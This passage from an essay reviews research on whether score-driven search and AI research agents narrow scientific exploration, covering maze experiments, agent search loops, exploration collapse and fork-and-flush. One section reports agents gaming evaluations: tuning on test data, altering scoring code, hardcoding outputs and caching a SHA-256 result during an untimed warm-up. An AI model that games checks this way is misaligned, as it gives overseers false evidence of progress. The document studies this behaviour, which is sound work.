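| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal. Suppose one robot is stuck behind a wall 10 units from the goal, and another is 60 units away but on the only route there. The first scores higher, so the algorithm copies it and tends to discard the second. Under the novelty score, robots that finish in a dead end score low once several others have finished there, and the search spreads out until some robot finds the long way around.

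In the hard maze, scoring progress toward the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random. In the medium maze, it always succeeded but took about 56,000 trials on average, against 18,000 when novelty was rewarded. Depending on the problem, searching by score can therefore be slow or no better than chance. Lehman and Stanley designed both mazes with dead ends, so the experiment can't show how common deceptive problems are elsewhere.

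A research field's benchmarks could resemble either the medium maze or the hard one. Neural networks around 2000 look like an example of the hard maze, because researchers who switched to them from support vector machines would probably have lost accuracy at first. But the maze stayed the same during the experiment, while better chips and larger datasets changed what neural networks could do. There may have been no way to make neural networks competitive in 2000, in which case the scores of the time were a reasonable guide to which method to use.

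Unlike the evolving robots, researchers can also think about why a method fails. Someone who knows that a network is weak only because it is small has a reason to keep working on it despite its score. A field also uses many benchmarks at once, so a method that trails on one can lead on another. Both differences make it easier to get out of a dead end than it was in the maze. But the pressure to publish can stop researchers from acting on what they understand.

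Lotfi and colleagues cite Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of scientific communities, in which researchers with more connections to one another agree sooner but are less likely to agree on the right answer. A leaderboard connects the whole field, because everyone learns at once which method is ahead. It may therefore speed up agreement but also make researchers more likely to agree too early.

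The maze experiment does not support rewarding novelty for its own sake. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could finish somewhere new just by wandering outside, and novelty search reached the goal in only five of 100 runs. That wasn't significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal, which succeeded twice. Research has very few limits of this kind, since there is no end of new but useless methods.

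Stanley described a related experiment with pictures in slides for a 2014 workshop on innovation. An algorithm that scored images by their resemblance to a picture of a skull produced terrible results, even after 30,000 generations. People had arrived at the skull by choosing images that interested them for other reasons, and the images along the way did not look like skulls. Stanley claims that the steps toward an invention, too, almost never resemble the final product. Backpropagation is one example in his favor. Lotfi and colleagues note that part of its mathematics first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on numerical errors. But many inventions, including AlexNet, closely resembled what came before them. The people in the picture experiment also used their own judgment of what was interesting, which neither a target score nor a novelty score supplied.

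## What research agents do when they are given a score

Lehman and Stanley's algorithm changed its robots' networks at random, while current research agents use a language model to choose each change. The model can read error messages and review earlier results, so in principle an agent could avoid a dead end that would trap a search that relies on random changes. Several groups have tested what agents do in practice.

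### The agent loop

Most agents that do machine learning research repeat the same few steps. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, built a common version of this loop so that they could compare different agents. An agent starts with a description of the task, working code for an existing method, that method's score, and a list of files it may change. It then repeats five steps:

1. Propose a change, such as a different training rule.
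2. Edit the code.
3. Run it, which usually means training a model and scoring it on validation data.
4. Read the score and any error messages.
5. Keep or discard the change, and choose which version of the code to work on next.

After 100 runs of the code, Zou and colleagues' software takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once on data the agent could not access.

Agents differ most in the fifth step. Suppose the original code gets 80% accuracy. Adjusting one setting raises accuracy to 80.3%. Replacing the whole network instead lowers it to 78%, although ten further adjustments would bring the new network to 85%.

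Greedy search keeps a single version and accepts a change only if the score rises. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, works this way. For example, it would keep an adjusted setting that raised the score but undo a switch to a new network that did not.

Tree search saves earlier versions as branches and can return to them. The AI Scientist v2 extends the most promising branch first and keeps a journal of what it has tried. It could return to the new network, but probably only after the better-scoring branches had stopped improving.

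Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and creates new ones by altering some of them. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, keeps several populations side by side. The new network could survive in one of them while better-scoring programs took over the others.

The new network is a small example of a deceptive objective, because the score drops before it rises to 85%. But a greedy agent can still find it. If the language model predicts that the new network will need adjusting, it can make the replacement and all ten adjustments in one edit, and the rule then compares 85% with 80%. How narrowly an agent searches therefore depends on both the ideas its model generates and the rule for keeping them.

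### What agents change

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the solutions that agents produce. Seven models attempted each of 36 tasks three times. The tasks included training models, speeding up programs and writing code for graphics chips. Each task came with correct but deliberately poor code, which the agent had between 2 and 12 hours to improve. The researchers kept each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort them into eight categories.

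The largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), was solutions that stacked several known techniques on a standard approach. Li and colleagues checked by hand every solution that Opus had labeled a novel approach, and kept the label for three (1.2%). Even these three used familiar components. In one, Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things in the picture were moving. None of the three came from the two models with the best overall scores.

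The true share of novel solutions could be higher, because the manual check could remove the "novel" label but never add it. The result shows what agents produce when only the score counts, but without a human comparison it doesn't show that people would be more inventive under the same conditions. Engineers with 12 hours to speed up a program would probably combine known techniques too, and nothing in these tasks would reward them for doing otherwise.

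Scientific problems probably leave more room for new ideas. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic staff and participants in its fellows program, tested four agents on 20 benchmarks from 11 fields, including astronomy, genomics and ecology. Each agent started from the best published model and had eight GPUs for 12 hours. On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published result. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average improvement of 10.4%.

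Nearly all of these gains came from routine engineering. Tuning hyperparameters was the most common strategy for all three agents that Zhong and colleagues analyzed in detail. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. Agents typically started with varied ideas and then narrowed down. An agent might find in the first hour that a different activation function, the formula for an artificial neuron's output, improved the score. It would then often spend the rest of the run trying learning rates and random seeds with that function. Late in their runs, agents also turned to ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models.

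Zhong and colleagues call this "exploration collapse". They also found that agents misjudged how original their ideas were. Opus repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training, as a creative breakthrough. An agent that makes this mistake can't rely on its own judgment to notice that its search has narrowed.

Some narrowing is sensible under a time limit, because an ambitious idea first tried in the last hour will rarely be ready in time. The evidence that these agents narrowed too early comes from a second experiment, in which Zhong and colleagues added three sets of written instructions. In the first, they told the agent to read widely before starting, prefer bold ideas, and act as a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning. In the second, they explained how to keep the chips busy. The third was an hourly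 checklist for judging whether the agent was designing creative experiments or just adjusting settings.

With the instructions, and the same scoring and time limit, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. On a benchmark about electricity grids, Opus trained the model directly on its violations of the physical laws of circuits instead of on labeled examples. This cut the error by 91%, compared with 64% without the instructions. But Codex did 12.8% worse than the published model on the same benchmark when it had the instructions. Results also vary from run to run. The three sets of instructions were given together, so some of the average gain may come from keeping the chips busier rather than from trying bolder ideas.

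### Idea basins and how to leave them

Narrowing within a run matters more because separate runs don't all settle on the same best idea. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight times on the same programming problem. Each run eventually stopped improving, but their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and large gaps remained even after much more computation.

To find out whether the agents' ideas differed between runs, Cai and colleagues mapped the programs that the agents had submitted. They had a language model rewrite each program as a description of what it did, so that shared coding habits would not make two programs look alike. The model then repeatedly judged which of two programs was closer in approach to a third. An algorithm placed the programs on a flat map that fitted as many of these judgments as possible.

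The programs for this problem formed five clusters, and each run mostly stayed in one area, which Cai and colleagues call an "idea basin". Across five tasks, such maps predicted 85% of the judgments that the algorithm had not used. Predictions based on which run produced each program were right 56% of the time, so the maps capture more than the differences between runs. They still depend on one model's judgments of which approaches are similar.

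Their remedy, fork-and-flush, works on a fixed schedule:

1. Start four agents from nothing, give each about 6% of the total budget, and keep the one with the best score.
2. Let that agent continue alone until it has used a third of the budget.
3. Copy its files to four new agents (the fork), but delete the conversation in which it had been reasoning about the problem (the flush).
4. Give each of the four another 6%, keep the best, and let it continue alone.
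5. Fork and flush again at two-thirds of the budget.

Under this schedule, about 72% of the budget goes to agents working in parallel. Since three out of four of these agents are discarded each time, more than half of all the computation goes to work the final agent never builds on.

It nevertheless paid off. Cai and colleagues compared methods on 13 tasks with the same budget for each method, then tested the two parts of the remedy separately on 11 of them. They rescaled the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1 before averaging:

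| Method | 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | Not reported |
| Flush without fork | Not tested | 0.55 |
| Fork without flush | Not tested | 0.57 |
| Fork and flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The rescaling makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Fork-and-flush raised the average score from 24.6 to 49.5 on one task, and from 72.59 to 72.81 on another. But fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks, so its advantage doesn't come from a few extreme results. The exception was a code-breaking problem, on which one long run scored 155.3 and fork-and-flush 144.6. Four shorter runs did worse still, which suggests that long, uninterrupted work helps on this problem.

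In a run on a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents stayed close to where they had started on the map. In its first submission, the fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step and reached a different cluster. The run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. Deleting the conversation made a jump possible but did not guarantee one, and the agent needed several attempts and a score to learn which jump to keep.

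Li and colleagues also erased agents' memories partway through a run, but for six of the seven models, the next version of the code was better on average when the agent kept its memory, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may not contradict Cai and colleagues' result, because the experiments differed in two ways. Li and colleagues deleted the agents' notes and the comments in the code as well as the conversation, while Cai and colleagues kept all the files. Li and colleagues also measured only the next version. Remembering its failures helps an agent immediately because it avoids repeating them, but the same memory may also keep it on its original approach for days. Li and colleagues report a few cases in which it did.

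The basins also show that repeated runs of one agent can cover several approaches to a problem. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, however, Tang and Yang (2026) doubt that agents widen the range of research ideas overall.

### Whether a broader search gets better scores

Zou and colleagues have published two papers called *FML-bench*, and they seem to disagree about whether a broader search gets better results. In the first, which came out in October 2025, Zou, Lam and colleagues measured how much an agent's programs differed from one another. Software turned the code at each step t into a list of numbers eₜ, so that programs with a similar structure had similar lists. Diversity was the average distance between these lists and their mean ē, over the n steps that produced valid code:

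D = (1/n) Σ ‖eₜ − ē‖

Agents with higher diversity scored better on five of the eight tasks, though some of these results met only a loose threshold for significance (p < 0.15). The correlation was strongest, at 0.84, on a continual learning task. Zou and colleagues concluded that agents should explore broadly.

Their controlled study of May 2026 used the same measure on more tasks and found no significant link between diversity and performance. Getting better scores early, on the other hand, went with a better final result. The two studies differed in many ways:

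| | First paper | Controlled study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 18 |
| Agents | 3 | 6 |
| Language model | Different models | GPT-5.4 for every agent |
| Code editor and other tools | Varied by agent | The same for every agent |
| Final result | Best test score at any step | Test score of the version with the best validation score |
| Correlations | Within each task | Across all 324 runs |

The first paper's result may largely reflect runs that ended early. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed 7% of its planned steps on average because it often decided to stop. Its diversity was 8.75, while the other agents averaged between 18 and 29. An agent that stops after about seven attempts has little chance to try different things or find a good solution, so low diversity and low scores would go together even if diversity had no effect on scores. Taking the best test score from any step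 added to the problem, because agents that kept going had more chances at a lucky result.

The controlled study removed these problems but introduced another, because Zou and colleagues calculated their correlations over all the runs together even though some tasks allowed far more improvement than others. They measured improvement as the gain in the test metric divided by the metric's full range, so a rise from 75% to 80% accuracy counts as 0.05. Every agent averaged at least 0.79 on a machine unlearning task, while none averaged above 0.054 on a task about training with privacy protection. These differences between tasks could easily hide a benefit of diversity within each task.

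For the measure that both papers used, the controlled study reports a correlation of 0.09 (p = 0.091), which is borderline significant under the first paper's labels. The evidence against diversity is stronger for another measure, the number of distinct kinds of solution per step, which had a correlation of 0.01 with the final result (p = 0.82). OpenEvolve had the highest value on this measure but came fourth of six. It never moved far from the original code, which shows that an agent can produce many small variants without trying anything very different.

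Task difficulty may partly explain the finding about early progress. Agents probably improve sooner on easy tasks, and their final results are better there too, whatever strategy they use. An agent that improves early can also keep searching until late in the run. Autoresearch was the quickest to make its first improvement, after about nine steps on average, but it reached its best validation score only at about step 91 of 100.

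All six agents faced the same tasks, so comparing them directly avoids the problem with the correlations. The AI Scientist v2, which uses an elaborate tree search, averaged 0.193, and the much simpler greedy Autoresearch averaged 0.192. The other four averaged between 0.132 and 0.178. Autoresearch came first on tasks where small changes often helped but next to last on tasks where they rarely did. This suggests that a broad search helps mainly when easy improvements run out.

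Zou and colleagues tested this idea with AdaptiveSearch, an agent that starts out greedy and branches out after a long stretch without improvement. It averaged 0.208, ahead of all the others. But they designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks, and its lead of 0.015 is small compared with the variation between runs. A test on new tasks would be more convincing. The fork-and-flush results are also consistent with the idea, since its runs lasted up to several days and had more time to get stuck.

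Both papers judge breadth by whether it raises the score within the run, so neither would count a losing method that proved useful later.

### Raising the score through flaws in the evaluation

An agent that keeps whatever raises its score will also keep changes that exploit a mistake in the scoring. Before their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot on 12 tasks, using the original researchers' code and data as published. On five of them, the agent seriously gamed the evaluation. It reported results only for a favorable part of the test set, used test data to choose settings, altered the scoring program, or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can do this without intending to cheat, because published research code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed division between training and test data.

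For the main experiment, they withheld the test data from the agent, had a second agent run the final test, and had a third inspect the record for cheating. The third agent flagged no runs. The inspectors were language models, but they caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, and people who checked a sample of the runs judged clean agreed with them. The inspectors could still have missed a kind of cheating that nobody had thought to look for.

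In Li and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 252 solutions exploited flaws in the evaluation, more than five times as many as were novel. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16, or 22% of its 36 solutions. The rate for all attempts may well be lower, because each solution was the best-scoring of three attempts, and that selection favors attempts that exploit a flaw. Li and colleagues describe a manual check only for the "novel" label, so the count of exploits depends on Opus's judgment.

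Agents can carry such tricks from one task to the next. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded what it called "semantic mocking" as a useful technique. When later asked to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint, it wrote a program that computed the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the calculation was no faster.

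These exploits make it harder to encourage unusual ideas. When agents in this experiment departed from standard techniques, they found a loophole more often than a new method. Telling agents to be bolder could therefore produce more of both, and a developer who looked only at the score could mistake one for the other.

### Agents without a target score

If a score makes agents narrow their search, they should explore more without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS but had not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Neither question came with a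 metric to improve. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the language model, and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the agents committed to one direction far too soon. In the personality project, the agent planned to compare three methods during 42 hours of exploration. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The other agent rejected its ideas one after another based on small, weak experiments, and settled on a negative result 40 hours earlier than planned.

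Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward, although they finished with more than half of their language model budgets unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

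Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. The agents weren't entirely free of scores, either. They knew the conference's reviewing criteria and got repeated ratings from AI reviewers, and both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. But these ratings came only after an agent had committed to a direction and written a draft, so they can't easily explain why it explored for five hours instead of 42.

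Agents therefore seem to commit early at least partly because of the models' own habits. The fixed-score experiments support this, because agents searched more widely when researchers changed the agents' instructions or deleted their conversations. The models may have learned these habits in training, where developers often reward them for completing tasks with checkable answers, but none of these studies examined this.

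The score determines which changes are kept and gives agents something to exploit. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents withdrew attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Researchers don't yet know how much the score adds to a model's own tendency to settle on an approach early. To measure this, they would have to give the same agent the same question several times, with a score to raise in only half of the runs, and compare how many approaches it tried with and without the score.

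## Whether automated research would narrow AI research further

An agent that settles too early on one approach does little harm if researchers treat it as one tool among many. Its effect on the field depends on how many people use such agents, for which questions, and what they would have done otherwise. The argument that agents would amplify the narrowing rests on four premises:

1. Agents help most with scorable questions, meaning those whose answers a program can grade with a number.
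2. Researchers move toward work in which results have become cheap.
3. Agents built on similar models propose similar ideas.
4. Agents produce enough work to change the field as a whole.

### An invented field

Suppose a field has 100 researcher-years and puts 60 into scorable work and 40 into everything else, such as explaining why a method works or asking whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Without agents, each researcher-year yields one unit of results. Agents multiply output by 5 in scorable work but only by 1.2 in the rest.

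| | Researcher-years (scorable / other) | Scorable output | Other output | Other work's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 60 / 40 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| With agents, nobody moves | 60 / 40 | 300 | 48 | 14% |
| With agents, 20 move to scorable work | 80 / 20 | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| With agents, 40 move to other work | 20 / 80 | 100 | 96 | 49% |

If no researchers switch areas, the other work grows from 40 units to 48 but drops from 40% to 14% of all results, so the field narrows only in share.

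The amount of other work produced falls only if researchers leave it. If 20 of its 40 researcher-years move to scorable work, its output drops to 24 units. It needs about 33 researcher-years to keep producing 40 units, so output falls below that once more than about 7 have moved.

The same productivity gain would also let the field broaden. Scorable work would need only 12 researcher-years to match its old output. If 40 researcher-years moved from scorable work to other work, the other work would rise to 96 units and scorable work would still produce 100, more than it did before researchers had agents.

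The example unrealistically treats every unit as equally valuable. Researchers probably learn less from the four-hundredth improvement on a set of benchmarks than from the fortieth, so the falling share of other work exaggerates how far the balance of knowledge has shifted. The amount of other work depends only on how many people do it and how much agents help them. The factor of 5 affects that amount only if it draws people away from that work.

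### Whether agents help most with scorable questions

Most figures on automated research come from laboratories that measured themselves. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

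A task can be well defined without having a score. For example, if a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run crashed, the researcher can easily tell whether the agent succeeded, but the agent has no score to raise. The definition therefore covers more than benchmark work, though it leaves out the vague early stage in which researchers decide what to ask.

OpenAI also sorted the text that its coding agents generated into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The amount of text grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. Text volume is a poor measure of planning, since a one-line decision to drop a project can matter more than a thousand lines of code. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

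The success rates of OpenAI's agents generally rose from January to July. OpenAI could calculate these rates only for tasks whose outcome it could establish, so they are little guide to open-ended work. Even on these tasks, people often had to step in. They intervened at least once in over half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls AI "leading", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

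IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Claude was therefore assessing its own contribution, which would inflate the result if it overrates its own work.

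The 26% is also a total, so it doesn't show how much of the work had a score to raise. Another figure in the index counts somewhat against the premise. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, meaning that it could do large parts of a task under close direction. Unless nearly all of Anthropic's research is scorable, agents must already help with a good deal of unscorable work.

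Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers give a clearer picture of what agents achieve when they have a score. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the earlier experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

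PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, the method has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, costing about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The comparison favors the agents because they could invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts to the scoring program. When the team tried one of the best ideas on a current Anthropic model with the company's training system, it gained only 0.5 point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they adapted the method badly.

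The later experiment, from August 2026, holds up better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to raise their scores on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

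c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so agents couldn't win by neglecting one of the benchmarks. If a method closes half the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is 0.

For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never been told about, and the gains carried over to larger models. The comparison with people is weaker. On deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, according to a summary by Anthropic. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each to write down an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

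Agents did much worse when Kirgis and colleagues gave them two open questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers. That contrast fits the claim that agents help most with scorable questions. But the projects differed in many other ways, and none of these studies provides the multipliers (5 and 1.2 in the invented field) needed to calculate how much more agents help with scorable questions.

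### Whether effort follows cheap results

Career incentives give researchers a reason to move toward quick, certain results, and agents make scorable results quicker and more certain. There is little direct evidence that researchers are moving toward such work, but the choice of problem in the August experiment is one small sign. Chen and colleagues chose to study failures such as deception partly because public benchmarks could measure success, and they contrast these failures with harder alignment problems that have no such tests. This was sensible for a first trial, but if other teams reason the same way, they will give agents many problems that benchmarks can score.

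An episode at OpenAI suggests that a laboratory will quickly put spare capacity into whatever work is easiest to start. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra fell by 59.2%, and increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline. However, the researchers who reassigned it were responding to a restriction rather than a drop in cost, and computers are easier to reassign than people with years of specialized training.

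OpenAI also gives a reason to expect people to move the other way. As agents take over more tasks, the least automatable ones will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. In the invented field, suppose that scorable results and other results are useful only in the original proportion of 60 to 40, because nobody can use a new method until someone has worked out where it fails. The field would then get the most from its agents by putting about 26 researcher-years into scorable work and 74 into other work. This would produce about 132 units of scorable results and 88 units of other results, both more than double the old amounts.

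This argument is strongest within a single organization. A company can't train a model until someone decides what to train, so managers notice when decisions delay the work and assign more people to making them. Nobody manages a research field this way. Authors submit papers separately, and each can succeed with another benchmark result even if the field has too few explanations. A company could therefore move people toward questions that benchmarks don't score while academic research moved further toward benchmarks.

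The hardest tasks to automate aren't necessarily open questions, either. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. If people use the time they save to check what agents wrote, they will be doing work that is harder to automate, but that work won't broaden the range of questions being studied.

### Whether similar models propose similar ideas

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang tested this premise. They divided papers from 12 scientific fields into 155 research areas by the earlier work the papers cited. In each run, they gave an agent the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. They tested five agent designs on five language models. The designs ranged from a single prompt to a system in which several agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The 232,800 runs produced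 219,655 usable ideas.

A language model summarized the research question and method of every idea and every human paper. Software then turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If each list e has length 1, the distance between two texts is 1 − eᵢ·eⱼ, which is zero when their lists are identical. Tang and Yang measured the breadth of n ideas in one research area as the average distance over all pairs:

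B = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ), for i < j

They also measured how far each idea was from the average of its five starting papers and how many of the following year's most common keywords the ideas covered.

| | Agents' ideas | Human papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 | −7.5% |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | −21% |
| Next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | −22% |

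The results support the premise about different models. Ideas from two different language models were 0.570 apart on average, and the breadth of individual models' ideas ranged from 0.518 to 0.572. Changing the model therefore added little variety, and the combined ideas were still less varied than the human papers. A field would not avoid the problem by having its members use models from competing companies.

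The low keyword coverage is harder to interpret, because a proposal that avoids next year's most popular topics might be poorly informed about the field or might offer needed work outside its crowded areas.

Agents mostly kept the research questions of the five starting papers and changed the methods. Only 10.5% of their ideas addressed a question that was not in those papers, while 90.4% used a method that was not in them. Language models made these judgments, and three of them all agreed on about three-quarters of a set of cases. If the pattern holds, agents would narrow the range of questions more than the range of methods, much as benchmarks do when researchers compare many methods on one fixed task.

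The comparison with human papers isn't entirely fair, however. Agents had to base a proposal on five abstracts, and an idea that blends five papers will almost inevitably lie close to their average. Four of the five designs could search for more literature, and their ideas were farther from that average than those from the single prompt. The human papers in the distance comparison only had to cite one of the five, perhaps for a statistical technique used in a study of something else. To separate the effect of the agents' habits from that of the assignment, researchers would have to give people the same five abstracts and ask them for proposals.

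Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of scientific variety. Like the topic counts of Klinger and colleagues, it can make a field look varied when every paper applies the same method to a different subject. It can also understate differences between methods. Swapping the order in which an artificial neuron adds and transforms its inputs creates a different kind of network but changes only a few words of a summary. The distances have no natural unit, so it is hard to say how much variety a 7.5% drop represents. Tang and Yang got the same result with a second formula, but they applied it to the same embeddings.

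Four of the five models were small by current standards, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was much more capable but accounted for only 2,400 of the runs, all based on papers from 2022, and developers have since released stronger models. The small size of the other four probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five, at 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the human papers in its sample.

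The study offers little evidence about AI research in particular. Only nine of the 155 areas belong to computer science, and these include error-correcting codes and radio networks. The difference in breadth in computer science was 0.032, smaller than the overall 0.045. In mathematics, the agents' ideas were slightly more varied than the human papers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

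People who use AI as a tool may also narrow their field. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Nature* that AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". Scientists have a good reason to adopt a tool that advances their own work, even if their combined research covers fewer topics. This supports the case about agents only by analogy, because using a tool differs from letting an agent choose the experiments.

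### A simulated field with one adviser

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates this conflict between individual and collective benefit. It builds on a 2024 argument by Messeri and Crockett, who distinguish between a monoculture of knowers, in which scientists have similar standpoints, and a monoculture of knowing, in which they work in similar ways. Developers build assumptions into every AI tool, and teams without the time or expertise to examine those assumptions adopt them with the tool. These teams may believe they are searching all the possibilities when they are searching only those that suit the tool. Messeri and Crockett call this an "illusion of exploratory breadth".

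In the simulation, 100 researchers each have a strategy d made up of N = 20 yes-or-no decisions. The success of a strategy is the average value of its decisions:

f(d) = (1/N) Σ φᵢ(dᵢ; Sᵢ)

The value φᵢ of decision i depends on how the researcher makes that decision and on Sᵢ, the settings of nine other decisions. A change that would improve the result in combination with others can therefore worsen it when made alone, so a researcher who changes one thing at a time can get stuck, as a greedy agent can.

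The AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. In each round, a researcher has a 10% chance of copying the most successful neighbor. Otherwise, the researcher either asks the AI or tries changing one decision within their own expertise. Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their own result. In the basic version, the AI advises everyone to copy those ten decisions from whoever is doing best at the time.

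Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety by counting the decisions on which an average pair of researchers differed and adding these counts up over the rounds. Uniform advice reduced this total by 25% on average, though the loss was worthwhile in some conditions. The value of each decision depended on its own setting and nine others. When on average at least eight of these ten settings were in the same half of the strategy, the AI's half was nearly a separate problem, and low or moderate use of the AI improved the final results. When seven or fewer were, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use left the community worse off than having no AI.

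The simulated community did worse for two reasons. Some researchers copied the leader early and settled on a good strategy before anyone had found a better one. Others spent rounds asking for advice that suited the leader's other decisions but not their own, which left them less time to explore.

The AI was more likely to harm communities of experts. When each researcher could explore only five of the 20 decisions alone, the community kept a small benefit from the AI. When each could explore 15, the community gained at first but often ended up worse off than without AI. If the same is true of real research, experienced AI researchers have more reason than newcomers to worry about uniform advice.

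Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two changes to the AI. In one, it copied a randomly chosen researcher from the top tenth, which helped only when the two halves of the strategy were nearly independent. In the other, it found the single change that would most improve each researcher's strategy. This tailored advice helped in a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use the community stayed as varied as before or became slightly more so. But this version of the AI had access to every researcher's decisions and the exact effect of each change, which no real system has.

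The uniform adviser resembles a leaderboard with published code, because it shows everyone what the current leader does. It therefore models the spread of winning methods better than it models agents that devise their own experiments. The simulated researchers also have no careers and recognize a bad suggestion immediately. Within these limits, the simulation shows that a field can lose variety and end up with worse results even though every member accepts only advice that helps, but it can't show how large the effect would be in practice.

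### Whether agents produce enough to matter

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As recently as May, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

These figures measure activity. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and an agent can spend all of it on an experiment that fails. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had grown considerably too. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, because agents don't remove every bottleneck.

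Agents are cheap enough to spread well beyond the largest companies. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of the language model, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. The $4 doesn't include the chips for training. The earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about $22 per agent-hour with computing included, still a small fraction of the human rate.

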